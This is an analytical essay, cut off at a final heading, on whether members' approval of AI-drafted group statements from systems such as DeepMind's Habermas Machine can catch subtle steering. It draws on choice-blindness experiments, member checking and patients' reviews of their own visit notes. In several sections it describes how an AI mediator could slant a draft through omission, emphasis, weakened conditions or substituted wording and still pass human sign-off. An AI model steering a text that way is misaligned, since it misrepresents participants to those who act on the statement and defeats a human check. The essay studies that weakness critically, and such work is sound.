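# Participant sign-off on AI-drafted group statements: what choice blindness, acquiescence and anchoring imply

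## What participants approve, and what their approval would have to catch

In group deliberation, people exchange reasons about a shared question, often to put forward a joint position. Citizens' assemblies, public consultations and committees commonly end with a group statement, a short text meant to express what the members hold in common. Traditionally a facilitator or a few of the members write it, but researchers have recently built systems in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, drafts it from the members' written opinions. The members then vote on the draft, rate it or sign it. This sign-off is their chance to stop a text that misstates their views. That members like what they read doesn't show that sign-off would stop a text that is only slightly off and leans one way because of the AI or the convener (the body that runs the process and sets its questions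 and rules).

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine has the fullest published record of any system that drafts group statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part.

A round lasts about 15 minutes and concerns one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a group, usually of five, has five minutes to write an opinion in private; opinions averaged 65 words. A generative model turns the opinions into a batch of candidate statements, for example 32 (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. Before any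 participant votes, the system runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings as ballots. It counts them by the Schulze method, a ranked-choice rule that prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

The members now see several statements. They rate how strongly they endorse each one and how well it is argued, regardless of their own opinion, and then rank them all. A real election under the same rule picks a winner. Each member writes a private critique of it, and the machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The members rate and rank these too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. In the three main sets of groups, they chose the revised text between 64% and 68% of the time. They knew throughout that an algorithm had written the statements.

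Some details of this design limit what approval can reveal. The machine mediator deals with each member privately, so a member sees the draft and remembers her own opinion but does not see what the other four wrote. Much of the voting is also comparative, and ranking the drafts cannot expose a point that all of them omit. Only a low endorsement rating or a critique can do that. Before members see any drafts, the machine has also selected, from many wordings, the ones it predicts they will approve.

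### Selection, emphasis, strength and wording

Steering means shaping a group statement towards an outcome that the group's contributions do not support. A convener could do this deliberately by instructing the mediator, but a model can also do it through an error that nobody has spotted. Tessler and colleagues grant in their 2026 paper that such errors could subtly bias the outputs. Group members are poorly placed to judge the system's design. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science*, which MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises, that trust in the Habermas Machine may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model.

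Steering by selection happens through what the text includes and omits. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 language models that summarised public comments on ten questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries scored about 0.036 lower for reflecting unusual opinions than common ones, while the gap for opinions picked at random was 0.001. The difference is small, and the scores came from a trained model whose ratings correlate only moderately with human ones, but the gap was in the same direction for all 18 language models. The Habermas Machine did better. Its first statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to their number, and its revised statements gave them somewhat more weight.

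Emphasis is how much room, prominence or repetition a point receives. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 225 groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities, with or without an AI facilitator in the chat. With either of two facilitators, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was lower than with none, by 3.8 percentage points for one and 5.5 for the other. The transcripts suggest this happened because the facilitators kept restating splits that participants had proposed, including eccentric ones, which gave those numbers more weight. Participants still preferred the rounds with a facilitator. The analysis was exploratory, and the facilitators influenced a decision rather than drafting a statement for anyone to sign, but the study does show that plain repetition by a supposedly neutral party can push a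 group in one direction.

The other two forms are easiest to see in drafts from the Habermas Machine's predecessor, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Strength is how firmly or how generally a statement commits the group. Five people answered whether the government should subsidise house prices. Two said yes with conditions on who should qualify, one said yes if the budget allowed it, one said yes if wages stayed low, and one said no. The draft opens with a flat belief that the government should subsidise house prices, and both of those "ifs" are gone. (The rest of it is one participant's opinion, copied almost word for word, down to a sentence beginning "I wouldn't want".)

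Wording covers cases in which the draft keeps a person's conclusion but changes the terms around it. Asked whether to ban smoking in the home, one person opposed a ban because nobody could police it, and added that people should not smoke indoors "in a place where other people live". The draft describes the home as "a private space" where people should make their own decisions. The conclusion is the same, but the draft replaces this person's practical objection with another member's principle about privacy.

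A draft can go beyond what participants contributed without steering them. *habermas machine*, a LessWrong explainer, follows a session on compulsory voting in which the winning draft proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which no participant had suggested. A mediator that could only repeat people would be of little use, and a group may want a compromise that none of its members had thought of. Members therefore cannot check a draft for steering simply by looking for proposals that nobody made.

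### The speed-limit draft

Bakker and colleagues print one example in their main text, picked at random from drafts based on three opinions about a question that divided the group, in this case whether to lower the speed limit. The model wrote 16 candidates, and a reward model selected the one with the highest predicted average agreement. The chosen statement begins with the belief that "speed limits are currently appropriate". It then calls for stricter enforcement, especially near schools and in other places with many pedestrians, and for more education about the effects of driving too fast.

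| What the participant wrote | What survives in the draft | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The higher limits are fine. Some lower ones, such as 30mph in built-up areas, should come down, with better enforcement. | Existing limits are appropriate; enforcement should be stricter. | Any reduction |
| Yes, lower them: less pollution, better fuel economy, fewer particles from tyres, fewer deaths, and journeys hardly longer. | Pollution and fuel efficiency, as topics for educating drivers | The demand itself, tyre particles, deaths, journey times |
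| Limits are mainly fine. It is good that they are lower around schools and parks. | Limits are appropriate; areas near schools need attention. | The approval of lower limits there |

One of the three wanted lower limits generally. The first sentence of the draft openly contradicts that opinion, and a careful reader should notice. The other changes are harder to spot. The draft still mentions pollution and fuel efficiency, so it seems familiar, but it presents them as things to tell drivers about rather than as reasons to lower the limit. It also leaves out the deaths, and an omission is easy to miss. In these experiments, each participant's own opinion was shown above the draft, so they could compare the two line by line, with roughly 60 seconds per draft.

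The draft is not quite the majority view, but a person who did all that would naturally conclude that they had been outvoted, because it reads like a majority view with a polite acknowledgement of the minority. Another participant also wanted some limits reduced, and the remaining one approved of reduced limits near schools and parks. A statement in favour of leaving limits on the fast roads alone and having lower, better enforced limits where people walk would have fitted the three opinions at least as well, and arguably better. The person who wanted lower limits could not have raised that objection without knowing what the other two had written.

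None of this implies that anyone at DeepMind wanted the limits left alone. A procedure that selects for average predicted agreement can arrive at such a text unaided. Nor does the paper give ratings for the draft, so whether the participants minded is unknown. (The groups had four or five members, and the experimenters sometimes withheld opinions from the model to see whether the excluded members would agree less, so the draft probably had at least one more reader.)

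Ratings are available for the smoking draft. The one person who wanted a ban in the home answered "somewhat disagree", so their rating did reflect the draft's outright reversal of their position. Another member had written that smoking should be banned around children, and answered "strongly agree" even though the draft does not mention children. The point about children may have been a passing remark. There is only one case of each kind, but they fit the suspicion that people react more readily to a wrong verdict than to a missing qualification.

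### What a successful objection takes

An objection has to get through four steps. The member must read the relevant part of the text. She must notice that it differs from what she, or the group, contributed. She must then put the difference down to the text; she could just as well decide that she had expressed herself badly, had misremembered, or had lost the argument. And she must speak up, in a critique, a low rating or a refusal to sign. Write $R$, $N$, $B$ and $S$ for reading, noticing, blaming the text and speaking up. The chance that one member objects to a steered text is the product of four conditional probabilities:

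$$q = P(R)\cdot P(N \mid R)\cdot P(B \mid R,N)\cdot P(S \mid R,N,B)$$

If $n$ members act independently and each has the same $q$, the chance that at least one of them objects is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

In an invented example where each step succeeds 80% of the time, $q$ is about 0.41, and a group of five has a 93% chance of producing at least one objection. If each step succeeds half the time, $q$ falls to about 0.06 and the group's chance to 28%. Moderate weakness at every step lowers the chance of an objection as much as near-total failure at one step, so even good evidence about a single step cannot establish how much sign-off is worth.

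The second formula overstates a group's chance of catching an error, because $n$ should count only the people in a position to object, who may be far fewer than the whole group. In the speed-limit case that is perhaps two people, the one whose demand disappeared and the one whose partial demand did. With $n = 2$, the figures above drop from 93% to 65% and from 28% to 12%.

Independence is also doubtful, because everyone reads the same text. Suppose half of all steered texts are clumsy, so that each member objects with probability 0.8, and the other half are so smooth that nobody objects. The average $q$ is 0.4, for which the formula gives a 92% chance that at least one of five members objects. The true chance is 50%. Adding members does not raise it, because a larger group only helps catch problems that some people miss by chance, and everybody misses the smooth texts for the same reason.

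An objection may also have no effect. On the seven-point scale that Bakker and colleagues used, the four ratings of the smoking draft average 5.5, between "somewhat agree" and "agree", so the average doesn't show that one participant dissented. The formulas give the chance that an objection occurs, but its effect depends on the convener's rules.

### A record of one's own view and a text for a group

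Checking a record of one's own view is easy to confuse with judging a text written on behalf of one's group. The record might be a transcript of a person's answers or a summary of what she told an interviewer.

Some recent work separates these tasks. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people rated how far a summary reflected their own perspective and, separately, whether they would approve of policymakers using it. On Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users, the tasks apply to different texts. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) explain in *HABERMOLT* that a user can open the opinion her agent wrote in her name and edit or withdraw it. The consensus statement is a separate document that comes from the rankings of all the agents.

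A mismatch means different things when I check a record of my own view and when I check a group statement. If the record departs from my view, it is wrong, and nobody can judge that better than I can. A group statement is supposed to depart from my view to some degree, since four other people had a part in it. A member who notices a discrepancy can therefore attribute it to the other members' views, which someone checking her own answers cannot do. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a group statement as the outcome of a fair process without sharing all of it. When they asked which text best expressed a participant's current view, the answer was the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and the participant's own original opinion in 33.3%. So approval can mean "this is what I think", "this is a fair account of where we ended up", or only "I can live with this", and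 a vote does not show which.

Most of the relevant psychology concerns the first task. In the typical experiment, researchers alter a record of someone's own choice or answer and see whether the person objects. These results don't apply directly to group statements, and it isn't obvious whether people would be more or less likely to notice a change there. A steered group statement should be harder to catch than a falsified answer, because participants can attribute what they disagree with to compromise and can't see the other members' opinions. But people who know that an algorithm wrote the text may read it more suspiciously than they would read what they take to be their own words.

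There are three main views of what sign-off shows. The most hopeful is that members know their own minds, so a text they freely approve after a chance to criticise it must be close to what they think. Sceptics point to choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has changed a choice or answer presented to them as their own, and conclude that approval proves little. Others doubt that most people hold a settled opinion before they see the draft. If most don't, the draft helps to form the view it is supposed to report, and there may be no definite earlier opinion for it to misrepresent.

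## Why approval is thought to protect a group

Approval is thought to protect a group partly because members know their own views better than any outside checker does. Suppose a member writes that she would accept a congestion charge if bus fares fell. Only she knows whether the fares were her main concern or an afterthought. An outside auditor, or a second AI model checking the draft, has only her short paragraph to go on. She can also refuse the draft by giving it a low rating, without having to justify the rating or prove that the draft is biased. Members also want different things, so a slant that suits one will often annoy another. If an AI mediator slants a draft towards lower taxes, the draft still needs approval from any members who want higher ones.

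Defenders of sign-off can fairly say that some of its protection may come before anyone votes. The Habermas Machine's reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings, so before members see any drafts, the system mostly filters out the kinds that people tend to reject.

The argument works only if members' ratings depend on how the text treats their views, and researchers can test whether they do. Members don't need to understand the system.

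### The opinion-exclusion test

Bakker and colleagues ran the most direct test, although they ran it because they worried that their model was writing statements anybody would like. Groups of five wrote their opinions, and for some statements the researchers gave the model only three or four of the five opinions without telling the group. All five members then rated the statement for agreement and quality, each on a seven-point scale. If the model had been writing generalities that please everyone, the members whose opinions were left out would have agreed as much as the rest.

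Members whose opinions were left out of a statement agreed with it less than members whose opinions were included. The difference between the two groups' median agreement, averaged across statements, was 0.47 points (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). For quality ratings it was 0.10 points (−0.05 to 0.25), so there may have been no difference at all. The excluded members thought the text was about as well written as the others did, but that was not enough to bring their agreement up to the same level.

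In a similar later test by Tessler and colleagues, 245 people in 50 groups criticised an initial statement and then ranked revised ones. Some revisions came from a version of the machine that had been given their critiques, and others from a version that had not. The groups ranked the revisions made with their critiques higher, even after the researchers allowed for length. So people do respond to whether a text takes account of what they said.

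Individual ratings match members' opinions less consistently. For the question about smoking in the home, Bakker and colleagues print drafts from several models with each member's rating. One draft called for a ban. The only member who wanted a ban agreed with it, and the three who opposed one disagreed to some degree, as the hopeful view predicts. Another draft proposed a ban only where children are present. The member who had written that the government has no place banning things in people's homes answered "agree", while the member who had written that smoking should be banned around children answered "neutral". Perhaps the first had softened and the second had been thinking of somewhere other than the home, but nobody could have predicted these two ratings from their written opinions.

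A difference of 0.47 is less than half a step on the scale. A member who would have answered "agree" with her opinion included would, on average, still answer between "somewhat agree" and "agree" with it left out. Ignoring everything a person wrote is also about the crudest form of selection, so dropping one condition from her opinion should change her rating less.

The average reaction of 0.47 very likely understates how people respond when a text really does omit their view. Many of the excluded members probably lost little, because someone else in the group had said much the same thing. On about half the questions, all the members had started on the same side. If half the excluded members had someone else voicing their view and didn't react at all, the others must have reacted by an average of about 0.94, nearly a full step. The even split is hypothetical, but at least some excluded members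 very likely reacted less for this reason.

The average gap isn't enough to calculate a catch rate, the share of altered texts that the person approving them objects to. If every excluded member's rating falls by half a point, the gap is about 0.47 and hardly anyone objects. If 12% of them fall from "agree" to "disagree" and the rest don't move, the gap is also about 0.47, but 12% object. Bakker and colleagues write in their abstract that excluded members were more likely to dissent, but for the test itself they report only the average gaps. A convener watching one group would be unlikely to see either pattern, because even with 530 people in groups of five, the researchers could estimate the gap only to within about a quarter of a point either way.

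### How often groups withhold agreement

Members do sometimes withhold approval. In rounds where a group began divided, Bakker and colleagues' best model produced a statement with unanimous support 40.8% of the time (interval 35.4 to 46.2), meaning that every member at least somewhat agreed. In the remaining 59%, each of the model's statements failed to win the agreement of at least one member.

However, unanimity is a weak sign of a good text. The researchers also tested the underlying language model with only a short instruction, without examples, tuning on earlier statements or a reward model to pick the winner. Its statements won unanimous support in 33.8% of divided rounds, and tuning and selection added only seven percentage points. This same model answered the house-price question with one flat sentence against subsidies, although four of the five members favoured some kind of subsidy.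 A threshold of "somewhat agree" is evidently not hard to meet, at least for British volunteers who were paid to take part and had no stake in the result.

Bakker and colleagues themselves warn that someone could present a consensus statement as a unanimous view when it isn't, or use it to justify actions the group never supported. A convener makes this easy by reporting only that the group approved the text.

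### What the Habermas Machine's endorsements add

A high rating would be more reassuring if another measure showed that the text deserved it. Tessler and colleagues provide a few such measures.

The researchers also compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 six-person groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members saw that person's statement beside the machine's. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and endorsed it more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but their advantage in endorsement remained when the researchers controlled for length. A demographically representative sample of 200 people, meeting online over three weeks, gave similarly high endorsements.

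The researchers asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They also rated them as less likely to represent the writer's own opinion, which is the closest the study came to measuring perceived bias. But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The members' preference for the machine's statements therefore can't be explained by greater fairness towards minorities, at least not any that outsiders could see.

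Better evidence on minorities comes from the texts. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to convert every opinion and statement into numbers, and used these to place each text on a line between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to the question. They then treated the group statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a combined weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the round of critiques. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appealed to the majority, the minority objected, and the machine's revision moved towards their position. If so, the objections had an effect, which is probably the best support for the hopeful view.

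It concerns only one dimension, though, which is where an opinion falls between yes and no. That position correlates at 0.64 with the rating the opinion's author had given the question beforehand, so the measure picks up people's stance reasonably well. It would probably miss a lost condition or a substituted reason if the text stayed about as favourable as before. The house-price draft dropped two members' "ifs", and this kind of measure might well record that as a small move towards "yes".

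All these results come from small groups. Tessler and colleagues (2026) concede that simply enlarging the procedure and optimising for endorsement might lead to short, bland statements with little substance. Everyone can sign a text like that, so the signatures carry almost no information. They add that it is already hard to evaluate a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions, for instance to tell whether it rests on opinions that the model made up. Participants typically wrote 65 words each, so 1,000 opinions would come to 65,000 words and take several hours to read.

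According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), critics of the Habermas Machine have repeatedly made a related complaint about groups of any size, which is that endorsement is not enough unless participants can also trace and contest how the text represents them.

### Member checking in qualitative research

Social scientists have relied on a similar safeguard, called member checking, for about forty years. A researcher returns the data or the interpretation to the people interviewed and asks whether it is right. In the 1980s, the methodologists Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln proposed that qualitative studies should aim for "trustworthiness" instead of the usual standards of reliability and validity. *Verification Strategies for Establishing Reliability and Validity in Qualitative Research* lists member checks among the methods they recommended for achieving it.

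The case for having respondents check a researcher's account resembles the case for sign-off. According to a teaching outline from UConn, the check shows what respondents intended, corrects errors, brings in further information and tests the account both as a whole and point by point. It also puts respondents on record, which mainly benefits the researcher, because people who have approved an account will find it harder to complain about it later. Similarly, a sign-off vote lets members stop a bad text, but it also gives the convener evidence of approval to cite if members object afterwards.

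David Thomas reviewed the published literature in *Feedback from research participants* (2017) and found little evidence that member checks had improved research findings. He thought they were useful for getting people's approval of quotations and case studies, and when a researcher cannot guarantee anonymity. He also considered it good practice to let stakeholders review a draft evaluation report. He thought member checks were unlikely to be relevant to research that aims at general theory.

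That pattern makes sense because a person can say whether a quotation is hers, but has no special authority over a generalisation drawn from thirty interviews. A group statement resembles both: it generalises across its members, but there are few enough of them that each can expect to find her own position in it.

Thomas's finding may partly reflect thin reporting. *Member checking* (2016), a commentary on the practice, notes that studies often just name the technique in a list of validation methods. If researchers rarely record what respondents objected to and what changed as a result, a literature review will find little evidence of improvement even where there was some. Still, one would hope for more evidence after decades of use, and the same uncertainty applies to sign-off.

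### Patients who read their own visit notes

The hopeful view has better data behind it in medicine, where many health systems now let patients read what a clinician wrote about their appointment. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) asked patients of three American health systems whether they had ever found a mistake in their notes, not counting misspellings. Of the 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 21.1% said yes, and 42.3% of those described the worst mistake as somewhat or very serious.

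A pianist who had made an appointment because of hand pain read in the medical record that they had not reported any. Other patients found the wrong eye listed for surgery, or a cancer they had never had. A colleague might have caught some of these errors by comparing documents, but only the pianist could have known what they had said in the consulting room. Sign-off is supposed to use this kind of knowledge.

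The protection was uneven. Patients with a high school education or less were just over half as likely to report a serious mistake as those with a four-year degree. Patients who had read four or more notes were about three times as likely to report a serious mistake as those who had read only one, though they also had more notes in which to find a mistake.

These figures don't measure the share of errors that patients catch. Patients reported what they believed were mistakes, but nobody verified those reports, and nobody knows how many real errors the patients missed. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that at least half of electronic records may contain an error, but a record contains much more than the few notes a patient reads. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 12.4% of 210 patients found errors, but here too the total is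 unknown, because the researchers couldn't check the records for privacy reasons.

*Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* (Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey that separates errors from omissions. It covered 12,334 users of Sweden's national patient portal, a quarter of whom had recently received mental health care.

| | Mental health patients | Other patients |
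|---|---|---|
| Had found something wrong | 51% | 36% |
| Didn't know or remember whether anything was wrong | 20% | 18% |
| Had found something missing | 35% | 26% |
| Didn't know or remember whether anything was missing | 31% | 26% |
| Did nothing after finding a problem | 41% | 42% |

Fewer people had found omissions than errors. Omissions may simply be rarer, but more people were also unable to say whether there were any, which suggests that omissions are harder to judge than false statements. About two in five of those who found a problem took no action. Bärkås and colleagues suggest that patients may fear seeming bothersome, and point out that the Swedish system has no digital means of correcting a record. A critique box next to the draft gives participants a way to report problems, but they may still worry about being a bother.

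Patients are much better placed to check a visit note than members are to check a group statement. A patient knows which foot hurts, can read the note at leisure, and may depend on its accuracy for her health. Patients' ability to check their notes is at best a guide to how well members could check the parts of a group statement that come from them, not its account of everybody else.

### The minority views that AI summaries lose

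Approval is meant to address a real problem, because AI summaries represent some people less well than others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the test of 18 language models that found a small, consistent penalty for unusual opinions, also reports results for people who saw themselves as a minority. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most people in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries about tariffs scored up to 0.08 lower at representing those who said yes than at representing the others. The gap was about 0.02 on the question of how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models were 0.07 apart.

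These models were condensing 1,000 opinions, which is far harder than condensing five, as the Habermas Machine did while giving minorities their proportionate weight. The penalty is also an average, so a reader could not see it in any one summary, where some minority opinions will be well covered and others absent. Whether anyone objects depends on whether the people whose opinions are absent realise that anything is wrong.

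People with unusual opinions may often not realise that their opinions are unusual. The researchers identified unusual opinions in two ways, by asking the writers and by having software look for texts unlike their neighbours. Only about 9% of the people identified by either method were identified by both. One person made the rare argument that tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, but did not feel in a minority. Another did feel in a minority, though their position was fairly common: they weren't sure what tariffs would do and wanted more data.

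This is a problem for the argument from many readers, which depends on the person whose view is missing to object. Someone with a rare reason for a popular conclusion will find the conclusion in the summary and may well be satisfied. She cannot know that nobody else gave her reason, or that the group has lost it. Someone who already believes she is in the minority may be especially ready to conclude that she was outvoted.

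## Why choice blindness suggests that approval proves little

Those who are hopeful about sign-off assume that people will notice when a text conflicts with their opinion. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have been testing a simpler version of this assumption since 2005 in experiments on choice blindness. Participants mostly accept the opposite of their own choice, so sceptics about sign-off reason that they are unlikely to notice a slant in a text written on behalf of a group of five.

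### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter laid both pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table so that the participant could explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, a card with the other face was hidden behind each picture, and the experimenter slid that card over instead. Participants then had to say why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

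The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants caught 46 of them, or 13%, on the spot. Each participant had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked little alike, they caught no more than 27% on the spot. In an earlier version on a computer, the researchers tracked participants' eyes and confirmed that they looked at the pictures before and after choosing, but these participants still missed nearly two thirds of the swaps.

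All these figures depend on what counts as noticing. The researchers scored a swap as concurrently detected if the participant gave any sign at the time that something was wrong. They scored retrospective detection from a later interview, which asked participants what they thought of the experiment, then whether anything had seemed odd, and finally, after describing the trick, whether they had noticed anything like it. People who said yes went through their pictures and picked out the ones they thought had been swapped. A correct pick counted even if the person also picked pictures that hadn't been swapped. With this generous scoring, total detection rose to at most 26% of all swaps. If the interview had ended with the question about oddness, it would have yielded only one retrospective detection.

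Only concurrent detection is of much use in sign-off, because a member who notices an error the next day has already approved the text.

### Reversed answers on moral and political questions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested the same idea on opinions. They approached 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general moral principles. The others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

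The trick used a slip of paper, lightly glued to the first page, that carried some of the statements and covered reversed versions of them. The participant rated the statements on the slip, then folded the page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second page. The slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue on the back of the clipboard and stayed there when she returned to the first page, so her ratings now appeared beside the reversed statements. Someone who had given an 8 to the claim that such surveillance should be forbidden now had an 8 beside the claim that it should be permitted.

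The experimenter asked each participant to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain their ratings. After each statement, the experimenter also stated the participant's apparent position ("so you do agree that ..."). Skipping a line therefore can't explain why so many people accepted a reversal.

The researchers left out reversals of neutral answers, since a 5 on the nine-point scale stays a 5 when reversed. Participants caught 41% of the remaining reversals on the spot, or 47% including those they said afterwards they had noticed. The study's best-known figure, 69%, is the share of participants who missed at least one of their two reversals, so it includes people who caught one and missed the other. Participants missed reversals of strong opinions too, including 31% of those where they had chosen a 1 or a 9. The undetected reversals moved answers by an average of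 4.4 points.

Almost nobody who noticed a reversal suspected that the page had been altered. They said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

A year later, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reported a study of voters. The researchers had approached people in Malmö and Lund in the last stretch of Sweden's 2010 election campaign and asked for their views on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as petrol taxes. While 113 of them filled in the form, the experimenter watched and secretly completed a second one that favoured the other side. When they handed the form back, the experimenter pressed a notebook onto it, which stuck the false answers over the real ones. This altered an average of 6.8 answers per person. Another 47 people went through the same interview with their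 real answers.

The experimenter asked each of the 113 participants to justify about four of the altered answers. Together they corrected 22% of the altered answers they were asked about, and 47% of the participants corrected none. Only one person suspected that somebody had tampered with her form.

Experimenter and voter then added up the answers together to see which coalition they favoured. For 92% of the people, the total put them in the opposite camp, and all of them accepted it as their own. This is the most striking number in the study, but it adds less than it seems to. The adding happened in plain view, so, as Hall and colleagues admit, anyone who had let the individual answers pass had no reason to dispute the sum. (Some voters also changed which coalition they meant to vote for, which raises the separate question of how settled their opinions had been.)

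### Reasons for choices nobody made

Participants who missed a swap usually went on to give reasons for the choice they had not made. In the photograph experiment, some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde, which cannot have been a reason for their original choice. Sincerely giving reasons for a choice one did not make is called confabulation. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Many remarks would have suited either face.

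Johansson and colleagues had independent raters compare these explanations with ordinary ones without knowing which were which, and the raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of the reports. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, then collected new explanations from 80 people. They used word counts and a statistical model of meaning to compare 163 explanations given after undetected swaps with 228 genuine ones, and again found very few differences. One participant explained that a woman they had in fact rejected reminded them of a good friend.

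Three raters read transcripts from the moral survey without knowing the participants' original answers and judged which side each speaker was on. The raters unanimously judged that 53% of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The strength of the argument also tended to match the reversed rating. For example, a person whose mild disagreement had been reversed to mild agreement usually argued mildly.

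A fluent justification is therefore no evidence that the person giving it checked the text. She can explain very well why she supports a statement using only the statement and some general knowledge, without comparing it with what she thought earlier. A convener who asked members to say in a sentence or two why they endorsed a draft would probably get thoughtful comments whether the draft was steered or faithful.

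### Swapped AI responses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the closest of these experiments to sign-off, because the swapped items were texts written by an AI. Wu was interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of AI responses and developers train a model towards the kind those people prefer. If people don't notice when someone reverses their choices, the method may rest on weaker preferences than developers assume.

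Fifty people, recruited through the paid-research website Prolific, each completed 20 rounds in which they read a question or conversation and clicked on the better of two short AI responses shown side by side. In ten rounds, a new page appeared after 0.8 seconds. It showed one response under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to write down why. In four of those ten rounds, the response shown was the one they had rejected. The page did not label the response A or B, and participants could not go back to the pair.

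They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. All 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 people. Wu gives an uncertainty range of about 6% to 14%, but that range treats the 200 swaps as independent. The real uncertainty is larger because so few people made all the objections.

Wu also sorted the written reasons by which response they described:

| What the written reason contained | Number of swaps | Share |
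|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Details found only in the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details found only in the substituted response | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that would fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant, asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, preferred a response that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and repeated its claim about the object's brightness.

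The 69 reasons that fitted the original response are harder to interpret. Wu takes them as a sign of implicit memory, in which people retain their real choice without realising that the page contradicts it. A simpler explanation is that participants had chosen a reason by the time they clicked, and typed it without reading the page. Either way, they wrote specific, sensible comments about a text that was no longer in front of them.

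The 9% detection rate may be too low as a guide to sign-off. Language models did the scoring, with instructions to count a detection only if the participant explicitly said that the response was not their choice. Someone who only complained that the response was poor was counted as having missed the swap, but in a sign-off vote the same complaint might show up as a low rating. Participants' preferences also seem to have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. People who barely prefer one response to another have little reason to be surprised when they are shown the other one. Most people who join a deliberation about their own town presumably care more about the outcome.

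In all these experiments, the share of alterations caught differs from the share of people who caught them. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports a repeat of the photograph experiment with 60 people. When the faces were neutral, participants caught about 34% of the swaps, but 27 people caught none of their three swaps and eight caught all three.

| Experiment | Alterations caught | People |
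|---|---|---|
| Neutral faces, *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | 34%, including retrospective detection | 45% caught none of three |
| Moral survey, Hall and colleagues | 41% on the spot, 47% in all | 69% missed at least one of two |
| Voter survey, Hall and colleagues | 22% of those they had to justify | 47% corrected none |
| AI responses, Wu | 9% | 78% caught none of four |

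For one member reading one draft, the share of alterations detected is the more relevant figure. Even that may slightly overstate how often people notice a change, because people who catch one swap start looking for others. When Johansson and colleagues discarded every trial after a participant's first detection, the detection rate fell.

### What an approval would be worth at these rates

An approval is evidence that a text is faithful only to the extent that members approve faithful texts more often than steered ones. In terms of odds:

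$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{approval})}{P(\text{steered}\mid\text{approval})}=\frac{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{steered})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{steered})}$$

Suppose a convener starts out thinking that a draft is as likely to be steered as not. Suppose also that members always approve a faithful text, and that they object to a steered one as often as participants in these experiments objected on the spot. The chance that an approved text is faithful then rises from 50% to the following:

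| Catch rate per person | After one approval | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (AI responses) | 52% | 55% | 62% |
| 22% (voters) | 56% | 62% | 78% |
| 41% (moral survey) | 63% | 74% | 93% |

A single approval is very weak evidence in any of these cases, but five approvals would be fairly good evidence at the catch rate from the moral survey. Individual failures therefore don't justify the sceptical conclusion unless the members also miss the same errors, or only one or two of them are in a position to object. The speed-limit draft suggests that the second condition is realistic.

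### Low stakes, politeness and trust

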